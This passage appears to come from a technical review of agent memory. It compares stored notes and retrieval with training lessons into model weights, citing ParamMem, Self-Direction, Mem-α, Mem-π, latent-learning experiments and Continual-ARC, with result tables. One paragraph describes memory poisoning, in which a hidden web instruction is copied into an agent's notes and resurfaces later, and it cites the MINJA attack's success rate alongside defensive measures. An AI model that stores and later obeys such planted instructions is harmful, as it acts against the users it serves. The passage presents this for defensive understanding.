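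In the same example, an agent could store a single note: "multiply the numbers, add 17, and take the remainder after dividing by 101." A model that can run code would then answer every pair correctly, so its ā would be 1 and the theorem would set no minimum. Xu and colleagues agree that the gap disappears once ā reaches the target. Their ā covers everything a system with fixed weights can do, including inferring a rule from examples or reading one in a note. The theorem therefore shows what follows if notes generalise badly, but it does not prove that they do. Researchers have to measure ā in each domain to find out.

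The comparison favours the learner. The formula assumes that training finds the right rule, and in the arithmetic example the learner already knows everything about the rule except one number. A language model trained on the answer for 7 and 9 doesn't start with that knowledge and might just memorise the answer. The learner's advantage also depends on the field having a compact rule. If every pair of drugs interacts for a different reason, d grows with the number of pairs, and a learner has to see most of them too.

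The experiments that Xu and colleagues cite are also inconclusive. In one from 2023, Marius Mosbach and colleagues compared training models on a few examples with giving the same models the same examples in context, and found that the two methods generalised about equally well to new domains.

### Three ways to train on experience

Developers who want to put experience into the weights mostly use imitation, reinforcement learning or distillation, and many systems combine them.

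In imitation learning, developers collect good trajectories and train the model to produce the same actions in the same situations. The model learns to reproduce only the agent's own words and tool calls, while the user's messages and the tools' results serve as context.

Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCore*, used imitation to move the advice in skill files into the weights. They collected about 3.4 million trajectories from real use, but the agent had loaded a skill file and then acted in only 3.2% of them. From these they picked successful runs in which the agent had followed widely useful advice, such as how to debug. They then removed the skill file and the text about loading it. This left about 10,000 records of an agent working well with no visible instructions, and they trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B on records of this kind.

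The test gave the models 348 unfinished tasks without the relevant skill file. Claude Opus 4.8, which had also scored the trajectories for the training set, graded each model's next few steps from 1 to 5. The average grade rose by 1.00 for the smaller model and by only 0.22 for the larger one. The harness replayed recorded tool results instead of running the agents' commands, so it is unclear whether the trained models would have finished more tasks.

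A version trained only on the edited records gained more, 1.23 and 0.45 points. But it also largely stopped opening skill files that it needed, such as those describing a private interface. With Qwen3 8B, the agent opened a file on 13.2% of the tasks that needed one, down from 50.0%. Liu and colleagues avoided this by also training on some records that kept the skill files.

Reinforcement learning needs no good examples to copy. It reinforces whatever scored well in the agent's own attempts, so an agent can discover methods that nobody demonstrated. But it requires many attempts and a reliable score, and the score gives little indication of which step mattered. Notes can provide temporary support during training, as in SKILL0, a system described by Liu and colleagues that gradually withdraws the skill text.

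Distillation starts from a model that does better with notes than without them. One copy, the teacher, reads the task x and the notes c. Another copy, the student, reads only x, and training brings its output probabilities closer to the teacher's. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write its own attempts and compare the two models at each token. As *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) sets out the method, training reduces the quantity

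D = Σ_v π_θ(v | x, y) · log [ π_θ(v | x, y) / π_teacher(v | c, x, y) ],

where y is the text the student has written so far and the sum runs over every possible next token v. D is zero when the two models agree completely.

Suppose the note is "reproduce the bug before editing" and, for simplicity, the model has only two possible next moves, running the program or editing it. The teacher gives these moves probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the student gives 50% to each. With natural logarithms, D is 0.51. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, D falls to 0.04, and the student will usually reproduce the bug without the note. Because the student trains on its own attempts, it also learns what to do after its own mistakes, as in the older imitation method DAgger.

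Distillation can be resource-intensive for an agent, because the teacher may have to carry out whole tasks again with the notes. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) proposes a version that uses fewer resources. It branches off for one step at a time and needs no further interaction with the environment. Neither version improves the notes, so the student also learns any wrong advice in them.

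### ParamMem: a trained model that writes reflections

Xu and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which builds on Reflexion. Reflexion tends to produce repetitive reflections, and agents with more varied reflections tended to solve more problems, so Yao and colleagues trained a separate model to produce more varied reflections.

For programming, Yao and colleagues assembled about 8,200 problems and had GPT-4o-mini list likely mistakes and write faulty solutions for each. They then trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on this material. For each new problem, the trained model writes warnings, which the agent reads together with its own earlier reflections. They used the same approach for mathematics, but for factual questions they trained the model to break a question into parts. Each agent had up to five attempts at a problem.

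The main rival that stores experience as text is DoT-bank, which retrieves trajectories from similar problems that the agent has already solved. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, the percentages of problems solved were:

| Benchmark | No reflection | Reflexion | DoT-bank | ParamMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 59.2 | 76.2 | 79.6 | 82.9 |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.6 | 58.7 | 64.8 | 67.0 |
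| MATH (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 68.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions across several documents) | 57.7 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (the same kind) | 40.3 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 88.7 |

The trained model beat retrieved text on four benchmarks but lost by five points on mathematics, where Yao and colleagues think seeing similar worked problems matters more. A version with both kinds of memory reached 75.5% on MATH, better than either alone. Cutting the training examples from about 8,000 to 500 lowered the HumanEval score only from 82.9% to 81.7%.

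This supports Xu and colleagues' position less than it appears to, because the agent's own weights never change. Training changes the model that writes the advice, which the agent then reads in its context. Without that advice, the agent would be no more skilled than before.

The two memories also contained different experience. DoT-bank had only trajectories from the agent's earlier work, while ParamMem had thousands of extra examples from another model. When Llama 3.1 8B generated the training examples itself, ParamMem scored 78.1% on HumanEval, slightly below DoT-bank, but still led by four points on HotpotQA. With agents of about 70 billion weights, ParamMem beat DoT-bank in two comparisons and lost two.

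Xu and colleagues write that ParamMem's advantage grew on held-out types of question, as their theorem would predict, but none of Yao and colleagues' experiments held out a type of question. The closest is the programming test, where the training and test problems came from different collections. ParamMem led DoT-bank by two to three points on that test, and by six to eight points on factual questions, where the training and test questions came from the same datasets. This is the reverse of the claimed pattern, although differences between programming and factual questions could explain it.

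Yao and colleagues also tested Retroformer, an earlier system that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write accurate reflections. It scored 43.5% on MATH with Mistral 7B, against 35.6% for DoT-bank and 28.1% for ParamMem. But it scored only 42.8% on MBPP with Llama, below the agent with no reflections. Yao and colleagues suspect that Retroformer had overfit to training data that differed from the test problems. If so, putting lessons in the weights does not by itself make them general.

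### Self-Direction: one adapter for each failure

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called Self-Direction that changes how the agent's own model acts. After a failure, the model reads its trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of how to handle similar situations. It is instructed to teach a procedure and leave out the answer. The system then trains a small adapter on these examples and saves it with a description of the failed task. Training adjusts at most 0.02% as many weights as the model has. The process takes about eight minutes per failure on one Nvidia H200 chip.

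The agent retries the task with the adapter loaded. If it fails again, the system unloads the adapter and gives the original model one last try.

With Qwen3.6 27B, the agent solved 64 of 165 GAIA questions (38.8%) on the first attempt and 92 (55.8%) by the end. Putting the reflections in the context instead gave 45.5%. Three plain attempts, counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, gave 49.7%.

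The comparison with the first attempt overstates the method's benefit. The system retries only the questions the benchmark's grader marks wrong, so its score cannot fall. Seven of the 28 repairs also came from the last try without an adapter. The comparison with three plain attempts is fairer. Self-Direction answers ten more questions correctly while using 2.1 attempts per question on average, though that average leaves out the work of writing examples and training.

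Kansal and colleagues then tested whether the repairs last. They took 185 earlier failures from GAIA, Claw-Eval (office work with simulated email, calendars and business software) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a Linux command line). The agent faced each task in three rounds, with up to two attempts per round. The plain agent solved 9.7% of the tasks in all three rounds, and the agent with stored adapters solved 18.9%. The adapters clearly preserved some of the repairs, but every round used the same tasks, so the test did not measure transfer to new ones.

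To test transfer to new tasks, the researchers trained 28 adapters on failures from GAIA's easiest level, froze the library and tried it on the 86 questions of the next level. The agent solved 35 on its first attempt and nine more with the adapters, for a total of 44 (51.2%). A second attempt without adapters would have added only two, for a total of 37 (43%). This is the paper's best evidence for transfer to harder tasks, but some of the seven-question margin may be luck, since the same untrained agent had solved only 31 of these questions in the main experiment.

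The test across categories was much smaller. Kansal and colleagues trained three adapters on Claw-Eval's operations tasks and used them on 24 workflow tasks. The agent solved 18 at first, and the adapters fixed three of the six failures. In one case, an adapter trained on managing scheduled jobs helped the agent write progress reports on several projects. Both tasks involve collecting the status of many items and finding what is incomplete. On Claw-Eval as a whole, two more plain attempts fix about a quarter of failures, so one or two of these three successes could have come from trying again.

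In a larger sample, GAIA questions of all levels arrived in random order. Across three settings, the system applied an existing adapter to 282 later failures and repaired 41 of them, or 14.5%. The rate was almost the same whether or not the old and new questions had the same difficulty. In a separate test, deliberately choosing the least similar adapter repaired 9.6% of failures, fewer than a plain second attempt did. A relevant lesson therefore seems to help with new tasks, but only by a few percentage points.

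Kansal and colleagues also compared other ways of keeping the same lessons:

| How the lessons are kept | GAIA failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Full Self-Direction, with one adapter per failure | 27.7% |
| One shared text file | 18.1% |
| One small adapter for all lessons | 16.7% |
| One larger adapter for all lessons | 14.6% |
| The least similar adapter | 9.6% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, since some of the percentages cannot come from the same set of 101 failures. Still, they fit poorly with the idea of an expert who has merged many experiences into general principles. Merging all the lessons into one adapter worked no better than writing them in a text file. The best version kept each lesson in a separate adapter and picked one by comparing task descriptions, much as a system with written notes does, so an agent that lost its adapters would lose its lessons too.

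### A robot arm that still needed its notes

Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, found almost no benefit from training on behaviour guided by notes. The task was to move a simulated robot arm to a cube. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, retrieved written lessons from its own past attempts, with a picture of each. Tu registered the hypotheses and main tests, then trained adapters for the same model on the teacher's trajectories.

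An adapter trained on the teacher's actions, its reasoning and the gist of its lessons succeeded only one percentage point more often than one trained on the actions alone. When Tu gave one of the trained students the teacher's notes to read, its success rate rose by 34 percentage points. The original model, with no adapter, succeeded 48% of the time with the same notes, about as often as the teacher.

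Tu withdrew the claim that memory had moved into the weights, but does not consider it refuted. The experiment had 100 trials per condition, too few to reliably detect even a ten-point gain, the smallest Tu had set out to find. It also used a single round of training and a small adapter. On a second, harder task, the notes helped by only six points, which could be due to chance. Like Kansal and colleagues' shared adapters, Tu's students had to fit lessons from many different situations into one small set of weights.

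### What Xu and colleagues concede

Xu and colleagues want companies to keep using written notes. They write that relying on retrieval "was the right choice to ship", and their practical reasons are much the same as those that supporters of stored lessons give. They would leave raw, personal and quickly outdated information in the store, and add a separate background process that trains selected lessons into the model.

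Nobody yet knows how to run such a process reliably on the largest models. Training on new experience risks catastrophic forgetting and can give too much weight to recent events. Developers would also have to choose which trajectories to train on and check that the model had learned a general lesson rather than memorised the examples.

Poisoning is a danger for both methods. If a web page contains a hidden instruction and the agent copies it into its notes, the instruction can return in later sessions. Xu and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA that planted its instructions 98.2% of the time. They also calculate that if one interaction in a thousand leaves a harmful note and nobody checks the store, the chance of at least one such note after a thousand interactions is 63%. A poisoned trajectory can also get into training data, where it might affect many more tasks, and making a model unlearn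 one example is hard. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to record where each training example came from, keep earlier versions of the model, block any update that makes test results worse, and put updates in separate adapters that can be switched off.

Kansal and colleagues also acknowledge that their adapters require extra computing power and storage, and that their system depends on someone or something noticing when the agent has failed.

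The largest experimental gap is that Xu and colleagues have not shown the frozen novice effect on a leading model with equal computing budgets for both methods. They propose a test in which an agent works in a domain for many sessions but meets each concept only in isolation, and then has to combine them. They would compare retrieved episodes, written rules, training, and a mixture of retrieval and training, all on the same base model. They would score each version with its notes and then with the relevant notes withheld. Xu and colleagues say their claim about performance would be false in any domain where an agent with fixed weights consistently matched one that could update them, given the same experience and resources.

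## The view that memory and training do different jobs

Xu and colleagues would keep written notes but rely on training for expertise. Other researchers give notes a larger and permanent role, because they think each method generalises where the other fails. Training on many experiences gives a model skills that apply across related tasks, but the model often cannot use a particular fact from those experiences in a way it was not trained to. If the harness puts the original record back into the context, the model can usually draw the inference.

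### Complementary learning systems

This view draws on a theory of how the brain learns. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) wanted to explain why damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, severely impairs some kinds of learning and spares others. A patient known as HM, who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue in an operation, had normal intelligence and intact older memories but could hardly remember new events. Patients with such damage also struggle to learn new facts and arbitrary pairs of words. But they get better at reading mirror-reversed print with practice, and after studying a set of examples, they can judge whether a new one follows the same pattern as well as people without the damage can.

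McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual episodes. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes its connections a little with each experience and so gradually learns what many experiences have in common. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. The animal should avoid that place from then on, but a system that learns slowly cannot learn this from one encounter. One large change to the system's connections might store the event, but could also disrupt what the animal knows about less dangerous creatures. Language models have the same problem, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

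The hippocampus could not handle all learning alone either. Its capacity is limited, and it stores even similar episodes as distinct patterns, so it tends to miss what they share. According to the theory, the two systems cooperate through replay. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus reactivates recent episodes, mixed with other experiences, and the neocortex learns a little from each repetition.

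In the comparison with AI, a model's weights correspond to the neocortex and an outside store corresponds to the hippocampus. Xu and colleagues cite the theory because an agent that only takes notes has no slow system that learns from its work. In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, including McClelland, use it to argue that trained models need a fast system. The original theory stressed that fast storage protects old knowledge while the brain absorbs new knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues argue that fast storage also lets a learner use an old experience for a purpose the learner did not have at the time. Not everyone accepts the theory as an account of the brain, and an analogy cannot settle how language models behave, so Lampinen and colleagues' argument rests on their experiments.

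### What latent learning is

Latent learning means learning something that does not help with the current task but might help with a later one. The idea comes from experiments in the 1920s, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the food or water they needed.

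Lampinen and colleagues claim that AI models mostly fail to do this. They sketch the claim formally. Let x be the text a model reads, t a cue that specifies the task, and f(x, t) the correct output. Training consists of sequences of the form

[x, t, f(x, t)].

Suppose the model has learned a different task, t′, from other examples. Suppose also that an input x′, possibly empty, lacks the information in x but has the same correct answers. The claim is that training on x with the cue t will not, in general, enable the model to output f(x, t′) when it later sees only x′ and t′.

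For example, let x be "Plato taught Aristotle". The cue t in training is "Who did Plato teach?", and the alternative cue t′ is "Who taught Aristotle?" Lampinen and colleagues predict these results:

| Question | With "Plato taught Aristotle" in the context (x) | With nothing in the context (x′) |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did Plato teach?" (t) | Correct | Correct |
| "Who taught Aristotle?" (t′) | Correct | Usually wrong |

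The model has stored the fact, since it answers the trained question from memory. It can also reverse the fact when the sentence is in front of it. It still fails when it has to do both. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Retrieval avoids it by putting the sentence back in the context, which turns the one hard case into an easy one. (Commercial models have read about Plato and Aristotle in both directions, so experiments on the reversal curse use invented facts.)

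Lampinen and colleagues claim only that training generalises badly in some respects. A model that has practised a task can usually do it on new inputs, and it also learns associations. If every bird in the training text has wings, the model may correctly say that eagles have wings even if no document says so.

Some earlier results look like latent learning. In one, researchers trained models on separate documents stating that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, the models sometimes answered in German. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a chain of word associations may explain this, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. They leave the exact boundary between such cases and latent learning to future work.

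### Four tests with and without retrieval

Lampinen and colleagues mostly trained small models from scratch to control what information the models had learned. In each test, a baseline model used only its weights, while another model also received retrieved documents, both during training and in the final test. The retriever was an oracle, a program given advance information about which documents were relevant. It always supplied at least one relevant document, usually along with some irrelevant ones.

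The first test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 input symbols into output symbols. Some training documents listed all the pairs in a codebook, some showed a message and its encoded version, and some did both. For certain codebooks, the researchers left some symbols out of every encoded message, so the model saw them only in the lists. The baseline model could reproduce these lists when given the codebook's name, and it could encode the left-out symbols when the list was in its context. When given only the name, it scored close to zero on encoding those symbols. The model with retrieval generalised very well.

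The models had to encode each message directly. A model that could first write out the list would have it in its context and might not need an outside store. This would be harder with reversals, because the question "Who taught Aristotle?" does not contain the name that begins the stored sentence.

The second test covered reversals. The researchers invented 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities. The baseline model saw 19,800 of them in both directions but still scored close to zero on reversing the other 200, which it had seen in only one direction. Retrieval again largely solved the problem.

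The gains were smaller in a test with more natural documents, which described a hierarchy of categories and their properties. The questions required reversing a statement, combining two statements, or working out a category's properties from its parent category alone. When associations gave strong hints, as with the eagle's wings, the baseline also did fairly well. When the researchers weakened those hints, both models did worse, and retrieval had a clearer but still limited advantage.

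The last of the four tests resembled the rat experiments and is the closest to an agent's work. An agent moved through a maze of rooms and could see only the five-by-five patch of squares around it. Each maze held 20 objects. The agent practised finding 15 of them and often passed the other five, which were never its goal in that maze. The researchers then told it to go to one of those five. They trained one version by reinforcement learning on images of the maze, and another to imitate the shortest routes, with the maze drawn in text characters.

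In both versions, the agent with retrieval reached the unpractised objects significantly more often than the baseline agent, but it still did much worse than on the objects it had practised finding. Navigating requires a long series of correct moves, whereas the code and reversal tests require one fact at a time. The imitation version also needed an especially helpful oracle. The oracle supplied only trajectories that came from the same maze and included the goal object, and these had to begin at or near the agent's current position.

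Lampinen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Retrieving irrelevant documents did not help with reversals, so the extra text alone was not responsible. Training the baseline on much larger batches of documents did not help with codes or reversals. The agents' training required them to reproduce everything they observed, so they had not simply ignored the unpractised objects.

### Practice at using what is in the context

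Having a relevant document in the context was not enough by itself. In the reversal test, about one training document in eight stated a fact and then its reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these documents, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right. In the codebook test, its accuracy was about 6% after they removed the training documents that contained both a list and an encoded message. The maze agent trained by reinforcement learning normally had five goals in a row in the same maze. With one goal per episode, it failed to find objects it had not practised finding, even with retrieval.

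A likely reason is that such examples train a model to use earlier text. If a document states a fact and then its reverse, the model can predict the second statement from the first. If every document contains one isolated fact, the model can do well in training by memorising it, so training does little to teach it to use nearby text. The models in this experiment received relevant documents throughout training, but they made little use of them unless they had also trained on single documents in which earlier text helped predict later text.

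The store therefore supplied the fact, but the ability to use it had to be in the weights. Ordinary text gives large language models a lot of practice at using supplied facts, because later sentences often depend on earlier ones. They may have had much less practice at applying advice from one long task to another.

These experiments support the view that memory and training do different jobs, but only for some kinds of experience. Almost everything the models retrieved was specific information, such as a code, a fact or the location of an object. The models had already learned how to encode, reverse and navigate by training on thousands of other examples. None of the experiments tested whether a model could learn a new way of reasoning from a retrieved document.

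The oracle also matters more for some lessons than for others. An ordinary search for "Aristotle" would probably find the sentence about Plato, because that sentence contains Aristotle's name. A general habit, such as reproducing a bug before editing, often shares no name or similar cue with the tasks it would help. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately set aside the problem of finding the right memory, so their results show what retrieval could achieve if that problem were solved.

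### The same information in the weights or in the context

In an earlier study from the same group, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave new information to a full-sized language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a set of examples, or placed the information in its context.

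One dataset described two groups of fictional celebrities. In the first group the name always came before the description, while the second group appeared in both orders. The model was then given descriptions from the first group and had to choose among four names. With the dataset in its context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it did worse than the 25% expected from guessing and was almost always wrong, because it kept choosing names it had learned to produce in training. Context also had a large advantage on syllogisms about invented creatures, a smaller one on reversed comparisons between them, and a very small one on questions about a category when the data gave only its parent category.

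Fine-tuning did much better when the researchers had a language model write out rephrasings, reversals and conclusions that followed from the documents, then added these to the training set. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the model with everything in context, and in many cases better. Weights can therefore hold this kind of knowledge in a flexible form if someone works out the implications before training. Kansal and colleagues' Self-Direction relies on a similar step when it turns one failure into a set of training examples. But the developer has to guess in advance which implications will matter, whereas an agent using retrieval can work them out once it knows the new task.

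Another test is closer to learning a skill. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, a little like taking a derivative but with different rules. For example, b^x becomes x^b, and "sin" becomes "meep". The model had to apply these rules to combinations it had not seen. With only a few examples, putting them in context generally worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples made little difference in context, while fine-tuning kept improving. This fits the idea of a fast system and a slow one, but the researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they ran fine-tuning on only three datasets at each size.

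With a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuning worked better than putting the documents in context on some questions, including syllogisms. Even the larger model had trouble with longer contexts, so on the largest datasets the researchers gave it only an eighth of the documents, which repeated many of the same facts. They did not test other model families or newer models that reason at length before answering.

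These findings also bear on Xu and colleagues' frozen novice, the agent that matches new problems to old ones without grasping the principle. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports a similar pattern in models trained only on artificial data. These models tended to apply general rules when the information was in their weights, but to compare new cases with individual examples when it was in context. Models trained on ordinary language, however, drew rules from their context to a significant degree, and larger ones did so more. The comparison with a novice therefore seems to fit small, narrowly trained models better than large language models.

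### Training a model to write notes

If using a store is a skill, developers can train it. In *Mem-α*, Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write better notes. The model reads a long conversation or document in pieces. After each piece, it can add, change or delete entries in a store that holds a short summary, a list of facts and a list of dated events. Another model, Qwen3 32B, then answers questions using entries that a keyword search retrieves from the store.

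Only the note-writer was trained, while the search method and the answering model stayed the same. The training used GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Agrawal and colleagues compared with rewriting prompts. Most of the reward came from correct answers and from commands that ran without errors, with smaller amounts for short notes and for entries that another model rated suitable.

| What the answering model could use | Average score | Average length of stored text, in tokens |
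|---|---|---|
| Notes by Qwen3 4B before training | 0.389 | 3,900 |
| Notes by GPT-4.1 mini | 0.517 | 4,800 |
| Two passages retrieved from the original text | 0.567 | 11,300 |
| The original text, up to 32,000 tokens | 0.588 | 10,800 |
| Notes by Qwen3 4B after training | 0.642 | 7,900 |

Before training, using the elaborate store gave worse answers than searching the original text without any notes. In one example, a user asked for advice about noise in a condominium. The untrained model left the summary blank and reduced several topics to a single vague fact. The trained model filled in the summary and recorded the advice and research methods the assistant had suggested.

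The improvement came through the store, because nothing else in the answering process had changed. But the store was better only because the model had learned to write it. In part, the model had learned to keep more. Its notes were twice as long as before, and on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, they were almost as long as the original text. On book summaries, it did condense the text, from about 15,000 tokens to 2,200.

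The scores in the table may be slightly too high, because they come from the same validation data that Wang and colleagues used to choose the best version of the trained model. On a separate benchmark, the trained model scored 0.592, against 0.502 for searching the original text. Some of those texts had more than 400,000 tokens, although no training example had more than 30,000, so the note-taking carried over to much longer material. All the tests involved answering questions, sorting sentences into categories or writing summaries, so they show that the model learned to preserve information, but not that its notes would help an agent carry out a new task.

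### Training a model to give advice or stay silent

In *Mem-π*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model, Qwen2.5 7B, to read a new task and write a hint for the agent, so the agent needs no memory store when it works on the task. Like the model in ParamMem, this model holds past experience in its weights, while the agent's weights stay fixed. It can also decline to give advice, which ParamMem's model cannot do.

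Training had two stages. The model first learned to imitate hints that an existing system had drawn from earlier trajectories. It then learned by reinforcement from whether the agent succeeded. For each practice task, the agent made one attempt without a hint and several with different hints. The difference

Δ = V_abstain − V_hint

compares the reward for the attempt without a hint with the average reward for the others. Suppose the agent succeeds without help, but only two of its four attempts with hints succeed. Ignoring a small penalty for long hints, Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and training makes the model more likely to stay silent on such tasks. When Δ is negative, the model becomes more likely to give advice, and training also favours the hints that worked best.

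With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, the success rates on 165 WebArena tasks were:

| Source of advice | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1% |
| Stored hint retrieved by keyword search | 31.4% |
| Model trained only to imitate hints | 35.0% |
| Model trained only by reinforcement | 37.9% |
| Mem-π, with both stages | 43.1% |

Moving the hints from a searchable store into the weights of the advising model added less than four points. Reinforcement learning then added another eight. Even when the model did not imitate the hints first, reinforcement learning beat retrieval by more than six points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from learning which advice helps and when to give it. The retrieval system was not trained on the agent's successes and failures, so the comparison does not show that stored text is inherently worse. MemRL, which keeps a store but learns from results which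 entries to retrieve, reached 34.0%.

Two examples show Mem-π's advantage over retrieval. In the first, a user wanted the top three items in a list, and the nearest stored hint came from a request for the top two. Retrieval passed on the instruction to read two rows, while Mem-π changed it to three. In the second, the nearest hint would have restricted a product search to one type of game-card case. Mem-π gave no hint, and the agent searched more widely and succeeded.

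Wang and colleagues report that the model offered no help on about 71% of the tasks that were easiest for the agent and only 13% of the hardest. They also report that its help raised success by 9.7 points on the hardest tasks and by less on the others. These gains cannot be right if the overall gain was 16.0 points, because an average cannot exceed its largest component. It is therefore unclear which tasks benefited most.

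The advising model had practised with a different agent, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, so its advice did transfer to a new agent. The test tasks were less new, because WebArena's practice and test tasks come from the same websites, and those in a second benchmark, WorkArena, come from the same 33 templates with different details. A model can do well on such tasks by learning how particular sites and forms work.

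### Training an agent to read fixed notes

In *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), Engram, a company that sells memory products, reversed the arrangement in Mem-α by keeping the notes fixed and training the agent that reads them. The agent worked with files and data from an invented law firm, an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's internal workspace. A separate agent had already written notes on each collection. Engram had also improved the reading agent's instructions with GEPA, Agrawal and colleagues' method for rewriting prompts.

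The agent could consult the notes, the original material or both. Engram trained an adapter with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and penalising expensive searches. After training, the agent's accuracy on new questions was 7 to 20 points higher with the same notes and instructions. Engram also reports that the trained agents beat leading commercial models that had the same notes, and that training cost 5% to 30% as much as preparing the notes.

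Both agents had the same notes, so the content of the notes cannot explain the gain. Training still helped an agent that already had good notes and carefully revised instructions, which counts against the view that text can replace training. The adapter may have learned a general habit, such as checking whether a document is out of date before relying on it. But it may also have learned about the particular workspace, because the practice questions concerned the same law firm or business as the test questions.

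Engram's evidence that the agent learned a general habit is that it still beat the untrained agent after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. If it had only memorised the old notes, it should have lost much of its advantage. But the trained agent could also have benefited from knowing how the firm organises its files, which the edits would not change. Giving it the notes and files of an unfamiliar firm would be a more direct test.

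## Whether stored experience helps on tasks never met before

Most studies, like Engram, have tested agents on tasks similar to those they practised on, and few have compared notes with training on unfamiliar tasks. Agrawal and colleagues mostly compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on benchmarks where both had practised. Kansal and colleagues tested whether Self-Direction transferred to new questions, but they compared it with a plain second attempt, not with notes.

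*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) is the fullest comparison so far between learners that store notes or programs and learners that train their weights. Both kinds practised on the same stream of tasks and were scored on the same scale, first on tasks they had met and then on 100 they had not. Notes and stored programs often saved a lot of effort on familiar tasks but almost none on unfamiliar ones, while training helped with both. However, a stronger model guided the trained model at every step, so the weights may account for only part of the improvement.

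### Puzzles that come back

ARC is a collection of grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, such as drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell or enlarging every cell into a block. The solver works out the rule from a few pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require basic ideas such as counting and recognising objects, but no knowledge of a company or profession, so an agent cannot improve just by learning local conventions, as it can in GDPevo.

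Standard ARC presents each puzzle once. Lenton and colleagues used programs that generate new grids for the same rule, so a rule can return but its old answer no longer works. They call the rule a task and each new grid an instance. Their stream contains 25 tasks with eight instances each, 200 in total, and at most four tasks are active at a time. A task typically appears about three times, then returns after a gap, sometimes of more than a hundred other instances. New tasks appear throughout the first half of the stream.

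For each instance, the agent sees a grid and a task label that stays the same whenever the task returns. When it submits an answer, it learns only whether the answer was right. It can also ask for a demonstration, another pair of grids that follows the rule. Each wrong answer and each demonstration adds one penalty point, with a limit of eight of each. An agent that never finds the right answer gets the full 16 points, however few demonstrations it asked for. The agent's instructions include these scoring rules and the fact that tasks will return with new grids.

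When the stream ends, the researchers freeze the agent's notes or weights and give it two tests. The seen test has four new instances of each of the 25 tasks. The held-out test has 100 tasks from another part of ARC, each used once. The agent cannot carry anything from one test instance to the next.

The two sets of tasks share basic operations that an agent could learn. A library of 160 small functions, such as filling cells or shifting objects, can express every rule in the part of ARC that supplies the stream. Another research group used the same library to solve 59 of the 400 tasks in the part that supplies the held-out test. An agent that learned these operations during the stream could, in principle, combine them in new ways.

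### Measuring what experience saves

Each agent also takes the tests with its memory wiped before every instance, which Lenton and colleagues call the reset. This is their no-memory baseline, and for the trained model it means the model before training. If U is the average percentage of the 16 points that the agent uses with its experience, and U₀ is the percentage that the reset uses, the share saved is

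S = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

Suppose a test has two instances, each with a budget of 16 points. The reset agent fails the first, which uses all 16 points, and solves the second with 8, so it uses 75% of the budget on average. With its experience, the agent solves the first with 8 points and the second with 4, an average of 37.5%. The score is the share saved, (75 − 37.5) / 75 = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the experience made no difference, and a negative score means that it made the agent do worse.

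An agent with perfect memory could score 1 on the seen test by answering every instance correctly on the first attempt. On the held-out test, an agent normally has to request at least one demonstration to discover the rule, which would keep even an excellent learner well below 1.

A similar measure covers the stream itself. The share learned is

L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*),

where U* is the cost of a perfect memory, which pays the reset's price the first time it meets a task and nothing afterwards.

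All these scores count only demonstrations and wrong answers. They leave out computing power and advice from a stronger model, so they favour learners that use a lot of either.

### The learners

The main experiments used two models. In the harness, without any experience, GLM-5.3 Flash solved about 95% of the held-out tasks, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved fewer than 20%. Lenton and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience:

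- **Demonstration cache.** The system stores every demonstration the agent buys and shows it again for free when the task returns. The agent keeps no rule.
- **Program library.** The model writes a Python program for each task. The system stores the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it first when the task returns.
- **Harness as shipped.** The agent works in prime-agent, an existing harness that can run code and keep notes. It learns the result of each instance before it decides what to save.
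- **Guided harness.** The agent works in the same harness with expert instructions, which tell it to write, check, save and reuse one program per task.
- **Teacher's notes.** GLM plays the stream and writes the notes, and Qwen reads them.
- **Adapter.** Qwen trains to imitate GLM by a method called DAgger.

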